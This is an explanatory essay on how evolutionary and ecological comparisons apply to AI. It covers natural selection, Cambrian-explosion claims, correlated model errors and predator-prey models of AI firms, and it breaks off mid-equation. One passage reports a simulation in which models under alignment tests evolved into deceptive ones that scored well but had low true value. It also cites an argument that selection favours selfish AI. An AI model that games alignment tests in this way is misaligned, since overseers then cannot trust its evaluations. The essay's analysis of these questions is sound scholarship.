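# Evolutionary and ecological metaphors in AI strategy, and which conclusions they support

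## When does a comparison with evolution support a conclusion about AI?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow terms from evolutionary biology and ecology. They describe a Cambrian explosion of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision), cast companies as predators and prey, speak of selection pressure on models, and call AI a new species. Much of this is only a manner of speaking. But writers sometimes use the comparison to predict how AI will develop, and then it matters whether AI resembles living things in the ways the prediction depends on.

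Axios' *The bot population bomb* (February 2026) is a typical example. It said that AI agents were now diversifying as simple forms of life did in the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, when they gave rise to a vast array of species. As evidence, it cited several new projects: Gas Town, a set of coding agents that monitor one another's work; OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers; and Moltbook, a discussion forum for bots only. It added that bots' share of web traffic had grown rapidly in 2025 and would keep rising as agents "begin copying and improving themselves". Later figures support the claim of growth. Cloudflare, an internet company, told Fortune (2026) that bots generated 57.5% of webpage requests in June. However, no single company sees the whole web, and the French technology group Thales thinks bots overtook people as early as 2023.

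The article uses the Cambrian image for several different claims, and separating them takes some knowledge of biology. A reader may reasonably infer that agents are becoming more numerous, but that inference doesn't depend on the comparison. Whether agents are also becoming more varied, as Cambrian animals did, is a separate question, because a million copies of one program add traffic without adding variety. The remark about agents that copy and improve themselves is more about natural selection than about the Cambrian. The article's closing forecasts, such as elusive productivity gains and multiplying security disasters, don't rest on the Cambrian comparison.

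### What natural selection requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* opens with one of Charles Darwin's examples, a population of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more pups. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread through the population over many generations, though nobody chose that outcome.

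In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument for evolution by natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the ways that matter for reproduction (inheritance), and the variation causes individuals to survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction). Where all three hold, the population evolves by selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation, and it remains the usual summary.

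The arithmetic is short. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the standard formula for the simplest case, with two variants that breed true and generations that do not overlap. If a share p of the population carries the advantageous trait, and its carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, then in one generation the share rises by

sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

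Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs and that long-legged wolves raise 10% more pups, so that p and s are both 0.1. After one generation the share of long-legged wolves is 10.9%, too small a change to notice. After about 46 generations it is 90%. The formula also shows why each condition is necessary. The share doesn't change if all the wolves are alike, because p is then 0 or 1, or if leg length doesn't affect breeding, because s is then 0. The formula also assumes that pups inherit their parents' leg length. If long legs came only from a good diet in puppyhood, long-legged wolves would still raise more pups, but the next generation's legs would be no longer than the last's.

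Natural selection requires that variants reproduce at different rates because of the variation. If a landslide happens to kill mostly short-legged wolves, the share of long-legged wolves will rise, but biologists call that drift, and there is no reason to expect the next landslide to do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, saying only that variants reproduce at different rates leaves open whether the variation caused the difference. Discussions of products often leave out the cause too. A chatbot may spread because its maker already controls a popular phone operating system, in which case we can learn little from its success about which style of answering will win.

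Lewontin's conditions also fail in some edge cases. Godfrey-Smith described variants that leave the same number of offspring but breed at different speeds, so the faster one takes over. He also described populations that meet the conditions but don't change, because selection keeps several variants in balance. The conditions are still useful as a working definition.

Four related terms are common in writing about AI. *Fitness* is the expected number of copies that a variant leaves, relative to its rivals. It is not a measure of strength or merit. The word "expected" keeps the definition from being circular. If "fittest" meant "whatever survived", Herbert Spencer's claim that the fittest survive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to 1864, would be empty. *Selection pressure* is any feature of the surroundings that makes some variants leave more copies than others. An antibiotic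 is the standard example. *Antibiotic resistance management* (Read and Woods, 2014) explains that resistant bacteria spread when they can reproduce despite the drug and it removes their drug-sensitive competitors.

*Artificial selection* is the same process when people decide which variants reproduce, as breeders of dogs and pigeons do. Human involvement alone does not make selection artificial; someone has to choose the outcome. *Tusks, testosterone and personality in male Asian elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports that ivory poaching has caused genetic shifts in the proportion of African elephants that have tusks. Poachers exerted that pressure, but they wanted ivory and did not intend to produce tuskless herds. Both kinds of selection can act on AI, since developers deliberately pick which models to keep, while customers and competitors may favour traits that nobody planned.

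The *unit of selection* is the thing that is copied and compared. Biologists have argued for decades over whether it is the gene, the organism or something larger, and the answer changes what we should expect. Some genes spread by getting into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, without helping the animal that carries them. In AI, the unit could be a single answer during training, a prompt, a model or a firm, among other things. A habit that helps a firm outlast its rivals may not help any particular model spread, so the claim that "AI is evolving" is incomplete unless it names the unit.

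### Ornament, analogy and literal description

This literature uses biological words in three ways. The least demanding is as decoration. For example, Axios predicts that the software business will "rapidly mutate", where "change" would mean the same thing. Decorative language like this needs no defence, but it doesn't support any conclusion.

An analogy needs more justification, because the writer infers something about AI from its likeness to something else. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives that models share as their genetic information. It then simulates populations of models under alignment tests, which check whether the models' conduct and goals fit what people want. Most of the simulated strategies collapsed into deceptive models, which scored well but had low true value.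 No single countermeasure stopped deceptive beliefs from taking over without a significant loss of fitness. These findings apply to actual models only to the extent that those models vary and pass on traits as the simulation assumes.

The third use is a literal claim that some process in AI meets the biological definition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes that "Darwinism does not depend on biology" and argues that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls the link between evolution and computation "not merely metaphorical", and cites Richard Dawkins's 1983 proposal that selection will emerge wherever the conditions for it exist. Other recent work assumes the literal reading and models it mathematically. In the model of *The Coevolution and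 Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection never favours alignment if people reward aligned and self-directed AI instances equally, and favours full alignment if the extra reward for alignment at least equals its cost. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit improvements that their parents acquired.

Whether AI systems literally evolve depends on whether they meet Lewontin's conditions, which don't require DNA or mating. Whether any population of AI systems does meet them is a factual question, with different answers for different units. Meeting the conditions implies only that the population will shift towards whatever traits leave more copies. It doesn't determine which traits those are, how fast they will spread or whether people will like them. Hendrycks recognises this and argues separately that selection tends to produce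 selfish behaviour. Some of his illustrations are lions that kill the cubs of rival males and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. These are analogies rather than literal descriptions of AI, so whether they apply to AI has to be checked separately.

Other processes resemble natural selection but don't meet Lewontin's conditions. Arthur discusses a puzzle devised by Dawkins, in which someone spins the 23 lettered wheels of a combination lock at random until they show a target phrase. At one guess per second, a person who respins every wheel each time would need about 10^25 years. A person who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter would need about ten minutes. The second method accumulates chance improvements by retaining them, but there is only one lock, with no population or offspring. Arthur calls the wider category cumulative selection, treats Lewontin's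 conditions as one instance of it, and counts neural networks among his other examples. So a system can adapt by trial and retention without undergoing natural selection.

### How to test an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied the standard vocabulary for analogies in 1966, building on John Maynard Keynes. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether humans might live on the Moon. Known similarities, such as the Earth and the Moon both being spherical, form the *positive analogy*. Known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none, form the *negative analogy*. Open questions, such as whether the Moon has humans as the Earth does, form the *neutral analogy*, and an argument from analogy is an attempt to settle one of them.

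Counting the similarities between evolution and AI does not settle whether the comparison supports a conclusion, although textbooks often advise judging analogies this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but this is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared rules have no bearing on flocking.

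Hesse therefore required the known similarities to be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred in the unfamiliar one. Her Moon argument fails this test because being spherical does not produce humans, while an atmosphere, which the Moon lacks, helps keep them alive. Bartha also requires a connection, but it need not be a known cause. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no mechanism linking those properties to that attraction. Bartha requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the familiar case, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

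A comparison with evolution gives a good reason for a conclusion about AI only if the features that produce the result in biology are also present in AI. The philosopher John Norton would add that no formula can check this, since every analogy depends on particular facts about the two things compared. He is right, so someone who knows only the biology or only the AI is badly placed to apply this test.

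Insecticide resistance supports a conclusion about antibiotic resistance because both are literally cases of natural selection. In 1914 the entomologist Axel Melander asked whether insects could become resistant to sprays. According to *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition*, he had found over 90% of a pest called the San Jose scale surviving insecticide at a site in Washington State. Someone could soundly have inferred from such cases that bacteria would come to resist drugs. Resistance grows in insects because they differ in susceptibility, pass the difference on, and face a poison that removes the susceptible. The same is true of bacteria under antibiotics, and the many differences between bacteria and insects do not affect this mechanism. *Structure of the Scientific Community Modelling the Evolution of Resistance* (2007) reports that hospitals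 found resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* within a few years of the introduction of penicillin in 1943, and that twenty years later 80% of hospital samples were resistant. Mosquitoes resistant to the insecticide DDT appeared in 1947, one year after its first use against them. The paper describes the evolutionary forces in such cases as "logically identical".

Another comparison between pests and tumours fails, however. Farmers who grow maize engineered to poison insects can slow resistance by planting part of their land with ordinary maize, called a refuge. *The economics of managing evolution* explains that susceptible insects from the refuge mate with insects from the engineered crop, which hinders the spread of resistance. This does not show that doctors could dilute resistance in the same way by sparing drug-sensitive cells in part of a tumour, because tumour cells reproduce mostly without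 sex, as Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from oncology*. The many other similarities between pests and tumours do not make up for this difference.

Sparing some of the tumour may still be a good idea for a different reason. Resistant cells often compete poorly when the drug is absent. Seyedi, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Resistance Management for Cancer*, describe how pest managers' practice of controlling insects without trying to eradicate them inspired adaptive therapy, in which doctors adjust the treatment as the tumour grows or shrinks. Oncologists got the hypothesis from pest control, but the support for it came from pilot studies in patients, which Huijben and colleagues cite as showing that adaptive therapy can slow resistance. They consider how far the lessons of cancer extend to other systems an open but testable question.

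Darwin was also careful with the comparison between breeders and nature. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that it made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he looked for support in the large number of facts that the hypothesis could explain. Analogies can also mislead researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nineteenth-century physicists who pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines of light spectra for the patterns of a vibrating fork, until quantum theory gave an entirely different explanation. The analogy gave them something to investigate, but they had no good reason to believe it. On the evidence that Axios offered, the Cambrian comparison is at best in the same position. It suggests measuring whether the number of distinct kinds of agent is growing along with the number of agents, which web traffic data can't show.

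## Is AI going through a Cambrian explosion?

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Over its first 13 to 25 million years, many kinds of complex animal appeared in the fossil record, including the earliest known members of most of the main animal groups alive today. Geologists call this an explosion because the fossils from the preceding three billion years of life are mostly microbes, with some simple soft-bodied organisms towards the end.

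Biologists call the main groups of animals phyla. Members of a phylum share a basic body plan. Insects, spiders and crabs, for example, are all arthropods, with jointed legs and a skeleton on the outside. Palaeontologists distinguish the number of species (diversity) from the variety of body plans (disparity), and one can grow without the other. Biologists have named about 400,000 species of beetle, all built on one version of the arthropod plan. In the Cambrian, the variety of body plans rose sharply. Far more animal species exist now, but hardly any new phyla have appeared since. A Cambrian explosion in AI would therefore mean that many new kinds of system appeared.

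### Causes and casualties

Researchers still disagree about what caused the explosion. Oxygen in the sea may have risen enough to support large, active animals. Some researchers have pointed to the genes that direct how a body is built, but these seem too old to explain the timing by themselves. Jellyfish, flies and humans share very similar ones, and when experimenters gave fruit flies the mouse gene that starts eye development, the flies grew extra fly eyes. Predation is another possible cause, because shells, spines, burrowing and speed all became useful once some animals hunted others. The explosion may have required several of these causes together.

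The zoologist Andrew Parker proposed a more specific trigger, vision, in *In the Blink of an Eye* (2003). He argued that once predators could see, every other animal came under pressure to hide, flee or grow armour. The fossil record fits this theory poorly, because trilobites, which have some of the oldest known fossil eyes, first appear in rocks about 521 million years old, well after the Cambrian began. Softer ancestors may have had eyes that left no trace, however. Vision also does not easily explain the variety of body plans. In 1992 the biologists Michael Land and Russell Fernald counted only six phyla, out of more than thirty, with eyes that form images. Those six contain about 96% of living animal species, so good eyesight goes with having many species, but most body plans lack it.

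The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the Cambrian's extinct animals famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989), which describes the fossils of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed some 508 million years old. Many of these animals seemed to fit no living phylum. Gould concluded that Cambrian seas held a wider range of body plans than today's, that most of these died out, and that the survivors owed more to luck than to merit. Later work weakened the claim about range. Researchers had reconstructed *Hallucigenia*, one of his strangest cases, upside down; the right way up, it looks like a relative of today's velvet worms. In 1992, Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills measured Cambrian and living arthropods and found about as much variety in one group as in the other. Many early animals did die out, with estimates of the losses between about 513 and 509 million years ago ranging from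 half to 80% of all marine genera (groups of closely related species). But many of those genera belonged to phyla that still exist, so their loss did not necessarily mean the loss of a body plan.

### Four explosions in eleven years

People have announced a Cambrian explosion in AI or robotics several times. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Gill Pratt (2015) predicted "a similar explosion in the diversification and applicability of robotics". He had recently run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest organised by a US military research agency. He mentioned the theory about vision, but he based his forecast on eight technical trends, including cheaper computing, better batteries and faster wireless links, and on two newer methods, deep learning and "cloud robotics". Deep learning would let robots generalise from experience, and cloud robotics would let them share what they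 learned over the internet.

Cloud robotics, one of the two methods behind Pratt's forecast, lets robots share what they learn. A trilobite that learned to avoid a predator could not pass the lesson to every other trilobite overnight. This sharing should make robots improve faster, but it should also make them more alike, which works against the variety that the Cambrian is known for.

Next, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, projected a "Cambrian explosion" of AI technology. BigDATAwire reported his projection in 2017, around the time of the company's Volta chip, and attributed the explosion to processing power, cloud access and machine-learning models.

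Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, takes the biology more seriously because she argues from what caused the Cambrian explosion. In *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World*, Li (2024) described a dark ocean in which trilobites became the first organisms to sense light. In her account, this brought on the explosion, nervous systems evolved to make use of sight, and intelligence followed. Her opinion piece *Time to look beyond language models* concludes that an intelligence based on vision is "more fundamental" than one based on language. She had co-founded World Labs in early 2024 to build AI that understands three-dimensional space.

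The argument has several weak points. Trilobites were not the first organisms to sense light, which even single-celled algae can do. Parker's hypothesis is one contested proposal among several, as Li half acknowledges when she says that sight "is thought to" have ushered in the explosion. Her opinion piece also says that AI is already in a modern Cambrian explosion, with a new tool every week, and that language models drove it at first. If so, the AI explosion began without an equivalent of sight, which she treats as the trigger of the original. Li may still be right that AI needs a better grasp of space. In her later essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she argued for this more directly, saying that leading models did little better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. That claim can be tested on current models, and its importance does not depend on the Cambrian analogy.

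By 2026 writers were applying the comparison to AI agents. Axios wrote that a series of striking projects had persuaded enthusiasts that bots had "crossed a key threshold", and quoted the investor Rohit Krishnan's remark that serious use of agents would soon mean a trillion of them. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) described "agent ecologies" on an internet filling up with synthetic minds that talk to one another. A biological ecology needs different kinds of organism that live in different ways, so a trillion similar agents would not form one.

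The proposed trigger was deep learning and shared experience in 2015, computing power in 2017, sight in 2024 and useful agents in 2026. Each of these developments was real, but the Cambrian can't show which of them, if any, was the turning point, because palaeontologists haven't settled what triggered the Cambrian explosion itself. Better evidence of a threshold comes from AI. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, traced a sequence from ChatGPT in late 2022, through models that reason step by step, to agents that write and test software. He estimated that the computing needed for the work had risen 10,000-fold in two years and usage perhaps 100-fold, for a millionfold rise in demand. The estimate is rough and Huang's company sells the chips, but other people can check it against sales and usage data.

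### How much variety is there?

According to a video in Huang's keynote, there are nearly 3 million open models, which anyone can download. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the podcast All-In, when asked how many models there should be, "as many models as firms in the world".

Some of this variety is real. The models in the keynote include ones that forecast weather, design molecules, steer cars and control humanoid robots, and a weather model has little in common with a chatbot. But 3 million is the number of files, and family trees of published models show that many of those files are modified copies of a much smaller number of base models. If every firm adapted one of the same five models to its own paperwork, Nadella's answer would come true with very little new variety.

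Agents resemble one another even more closely. Huang described OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, as software that calls on a language model, uses tools and files, keeps a schedule, splits a task into steps and starts other agents to help. With small changes, that description would fit most agents on the market. He called OpenClaw the most popular open-source project in history and told every company to adopt a strategy for it, as they once had to for Linux. If companies follow his advice, agents will multiply while sharing a common design. Beetles, the most common example of diversity without much disparity, did the same.

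Many AI products also depend on a few suppliers. According to Huang, new AI companies either produce tokens, the units of text that models process, or add value to tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. OpenClaw sends its harder work to models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Five cloud companies account for 60% of NVIDIA's business. In robotics, where Pratt expected diversification, Huang had 110 robots at his event and said he could hardly think of a robot maker that did not work with NVIDIA. The company supplies computers for training, for simulation and for the robot itself. This evidence does not measure the market share of the leading model developers.

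### When models are wrong together

Products with a common base might still behave differently, and one way to check is to see whether they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counts how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. It leaves out correct answers because any two good models will agree on those.

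Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly at random would choose the same option a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. One Helm pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

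Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. For Helm, their regression predicts about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, by contrast, a shared company adds nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8, while the same gain in accuracy adds 5.

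Random error is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human students fall for them too. Test-setters also make mistakes, so two models that agree on a supposedly wrong answer may both be right. Both problems probably grow with accuracy, because trick questions and faulty ones make up a larger share of the questions that strong models still miss. The finding that better models err more alike may therefore overstate how far they are converging. A comparison with people would help. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did on creative tasks, which have no answer key that could be wrong.

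Earlier and later studies support the same conclusion. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models chose at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one should attract about 23% of them. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Those seven questions are also the most likely to have a faulty answer key.

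*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a group of models could make up for its members' mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. In the test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The models still differed enough that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one, and a user would have needed the answers in advance to know which model was best.

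Shared mistakes also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself. This happened because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. Coding agents that monitor one another, as in Gas Town, could have the same problem if they run on similar models.

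A simulated job market shows how this could affect people. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions, then assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down, so shared error may not explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to get a second opinion than the number of firms would suggest.

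These studies measure only answers. Two agents that use the same model may have different tools, memories and permissions, and a customer may reasonably care more about those. The shared model matters most to someone who relies on one product to work when another fails.

### Bets, failures and rules

Huang told his audience that "the diversity of AI is also its resilience", by which he meant that demand for AI comes from many industries and kinds of customer. An investor could draw a similar lesson from the Cambrian. Nobody could have picked the winners at the time, which is a good reason to back many entrants, provided they can fail separately. Suppose an investor backs ten start-ups, each with a 20% chance of success. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 11%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as one supplier's prices or one model's reliability,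 that chance could be as high as 80%. Cambrian species also shared risks, as the mass extinctions show. The investor therefore needs to examine the companies' suppliers and customers to see how much they have in common.

The personal essay *Most AI Companies Will Die the Way Most Cambrian Species Did* uses the comparison to predict that most AI companies will fail. It matches early single-celled life with spam filters, complex cells with deep learning, and the Cambrian explosion with today's large models and agents. The prediction may well come true, but ordinary business statistics already make it likely. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years. The Cambrian is a poor guide to whether AI start-ups fail more often than that. Genera disappeared over millions of years, and an animal could not change its body plan to survive.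 A start-up can switch to another model in an afternoon, and may last for years on investors' money, of which Huang put the recent total for AI start-ups at $150 billion.

The Cambrian comparison is also a poor basis for deciding when to regulate AI, because no one in the Cambrian had to weigh the harm done by waiting against the harm done by a badly drafted rule. That balance depends on what a particular kind of AI system is doing, who bears the damage, and how hard the rule would be to change later. The comparison could support waiting until it is clear which forms of AI will last. It could just as easily support acting before designs settle, since the body plans that became established in the Cambrian have lasted for half a billion years. The people who use the comparison tend to sound more cautious than the argument for waiting would suggest. Discover's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion'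 Means* quotes Pratt's warning that the explosion in robotics "looms as a disruptive economic force", and Axios called the agent boom a "massive uncontrolled experiment".

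## Do AI companies compete like predators and prey?

Many AI products run on models from a few developers, and those developers sell products of their own. A start-up that makes a coding assistant may buy its model from a company with a rival assistant. People in the industry often warn that the next model will swallow the products built on the last one. Economists and management writers have argued since 1950 about whether companies live and die as animals do, and they found most of the weak points in the comparison long before AI start-ups existed.

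### Survival without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that firms cannot maximise their profits when the future is uncertain, although economics textbooks assume that they do. Each action has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance which action will earn the most. Alchian thought that economists could still make predictions, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners intended.

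He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the surviving traffic will be, although no traveller planned it. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed course.

Long survival is weak evidence of skill. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again, and after ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Before crediting a firm's long survival to its management, we need to know how many similar firms started out. The same applies to an AI start-up that has lasted through three generations of models.

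Alchian's travellers meet only two of Lewontin's conditions. They vary and they survive at different rates, but they don't inherit their choice of road. For firms, Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and they sometimes copy it badly and hit on an improvement.

Profit has not reliably determined which AI companies survive, because investors covered the leading model developers' losses for years. If investors believed in its future, a company that lost billions could outgrow one that broke even. Choosing survivors based on a forecast is more like pigeon breeding than the selection by profit in Alchian's petrol station example. His argument applies better to small firms that cannot raise more money.

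### Penrose's objection

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked the use of biology in theories of the firm, including Alchian's. She argued that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common, which is close to Bartha's test. Her main complaint, according to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, was that biological accounts have no place for the motives and plans of the people who run firms. She thought that calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained.

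Penrose's argument about new entrants is particularly useful for AI. Darwin inferred a struggle for existence from two facts, that organisms tend to multiply geometrically and that their numbers stay roughly constant. Penrose put this in economic terms, arguing that nature is competitive because the way organisms reproduce always creates too many entrants. Wolves have pups whether or not there is food for them, but founders start companies when they expect to make money. Unlike an animal, which can't choose whether to be born, a founder who thinks a model developer will copy her product may never build it.

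Penrose also distrusted the politics of such comparisons. She cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest", and warned that biological language made a firm's growth look natural and inevitable. The same objection can be made to the claim that competition leaves AI companies no choice. Levallois finds no direct evidence that the politics of the time dictated Penrose's view, and says she later became much friendlier to evolutionary economics.

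Alchian had already conceded that firms act with a purpose, but argued that selection matters anyway. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive and the average firm comes to use less labour. Alchian's theory predicts which practices will last, but Penrose wanted to know why anyone had tried them. Selection explains less about an industry when firms can change their practices quickly, because the average can change as firms copy their rivals, even if none of them fail.

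The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman built a field of research on the premise that most organisations cannot change quickly. In *The population ecology of organizations* (1977), they argued that this inertia justified using models of competition and selection, as an alternative to the usual view that managers adapt their organisations to new conditions. If newspapers or breweries can't rebuild themselves when their surroundings change, their industries will change mainly because some firms close and different ones open. According to Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and institutionalists*, researchers in the field ask why there are so many kinds of organisation and answer with models from population biology and human demography.

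AI companies differ widely in inertia. A developer that has signed data-centre contracts is committed for years, while a company that sells software built on someone else's model can change much faster. The coding tool Cursor, for example, relied heavily on models from Anthropic and other developers. Anthropic began to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, in 2025, and Cursor released its own model that October. Ecological models that treat firms as fixed would not have predicted that response.

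### The business ecosystem

The management consultant James Moore brought ecology to a wide audience of executives. *Predators and Prey* (Moore, 1993) proposed that a company belongs to a "business ecosystem", a community of suppliers, partners and customers that forms around an innovation and often spans several industries. Moore described four stages: birth, expansion, leadership, and self-renewal or death. He compared companies to the lion and the antelope in the leadership stage, when companies that have built a market together fight over who controls it.

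Moore's main case is the personal computer. IBM entered the market in 1981 with a design open to outside suppliers. It bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, then a tiny company. IBM's PC sales rose from $500 million in 1982 to $5.65 billion in 1986. But its suppliers weren't exclusive to IBM, even though it had invested $250 million in Intel in 1983. Intel and Microsoft also sold to makers of compatible machines, which undercut IBM. Moore put gross margins in 1993 at about 80% for Microsoft, 40% to 50% for Intel's new chips and about 30% for IBM's PC business.

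Despite the article's title, none of these companies preyed on another. IBM bought parts from willing suppliers and lost most of the profit because buyers came to care more about the parts than about the IBM brand. Moore explained this by bargaining power, which in his account comes from having something the others need and "being the only practical source" of it. That explanation doesn't depend on the predator-prey metaphor. Moore also wrote that a strictly biological metaphor is no longer useful when it comes to the conscious choices people make about a business community's direction.

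Later writers broadened the term "ecosystem." *Strategy as ecology*, Johnson's (2004) summary of Marco Iansiti and Roy Levien's work, defines a company's ecosystem as everyone who affects the company directly or indirectly. Every company has an ecosystem in that sense, so knowing that an AI company has one doesn't help an investor predict who will keep the profits.

Moore's IBM case is more helpful because it shows that size and an early start did not determine which companies kept the profit. If customers see models as interchangeable, the product companies that deal directly with customers may keep most of the profit. If one model is much better than the rest, its developer can charge the product companies more or sell to their customers directly.

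### What it means to be eaten by a model

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would "steamroll" start-ups that had bet on its models not getting much better. Many start-ups had sold products that made up for a weakness in the current model, such as its inability to read long documents, and the next model often didn't have that weakness. In 2025 the worry extended to more complete products, as AI developers released coding tools and research assistants that competed with those of their own customers. Investors had similar worries about established companies. In February 2026, shares in sellers of legal information, including Thomson Reuters and RELX, fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal work.

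Huang divides AI companies into those that produce tokens and those that add value to them, which places the same firms in a supply chain. A start-up is then a developer's customer, and the developer loses income when the start-up closes. The same two firms can be supplier and customer as well as predator and prey.

### The predator needs the prey

In the 1920s the scientist Alfred Lotka and the mathematician Vito Volterra independently wrote down the standard equations for a predator and its prey. With N for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, they are

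dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Without predators, prey multiply at the rate r. Predators catch prey at a rate that depends on the sizes of both populations and on the predators' hunting success, a. Each catch adds b new predators on average, and predators die at the rate m.

Suppose that, measured per year, r is 0.5, a is 0.01, b is 0.2 and m is 0.2. The two populations then balance at 100 prey and 50 predators. Away from that point they cycle. Plentiful prey feed more predators, which reduce the prey, and then the predators starve and the prey recover. Because the predators' growth depends entirely on the prey, the second equation reduces to −mP if the prey vanish, and only about 14% of the predators are left after ten years.

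In these equations, if prey start to breed twice as fast, so that r rises to 1, the balance moves to 100 prey and 100 predators. The extra prey all go to feed extra predators. If start-ups were the prey of model developers, a government scheme that doubled the rate at which people founded start-ups would not increase their number in the long run, and would only enlarge the developers. The equations also imply that developers would decline after a wave of start-up failures.

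Whether the predator-prey comparison applies to AI depends on where the developer's revenue comes from. Imagine a start-up that earns $100 million a year from its customers and pays $60 million of it to a developer for the use of a model. If the developer launches its own version and wins all those customers at the same prices, it gains $100 million in sales but loses the start-up's $60 million, so its revenue rises by $40 million. That gain comes from the customers, whom the developer could have served even if the start-up had never existed. The two firms are more like grazing animals sharing a pasture, although the developer also supplied a model the start-up needed.

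The one real form of dependence is learning from other companies' experiments. Moore observed that established companies often do well to wait while small ones find out what customers want, and then copy the successful ideas on a larger scale. A developer that learned what to build mainly by watching its customers experiment would suffer if they stopped. But it would lose less than a starving predator, and more slowly, because it could keep selling what it had already built. Penrose's point about entry also suggests that founders would experiment less as soon as they expected to be copied, well before any of them went out of business.

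### Competing for the same customers

Lotka and Volterra also gave their names to a pair of equations for species that compete for the same resources. Hannan and Freeman's successors use them for organisations. As *Competition and Cooperation* explains, organisations compete when they rely on some of the same resources to get started, grow and survive, and in these equations a larger rival population lowers the number that the surroundings can support. For two firms with N₁ and N₂ customers, the equations are

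dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

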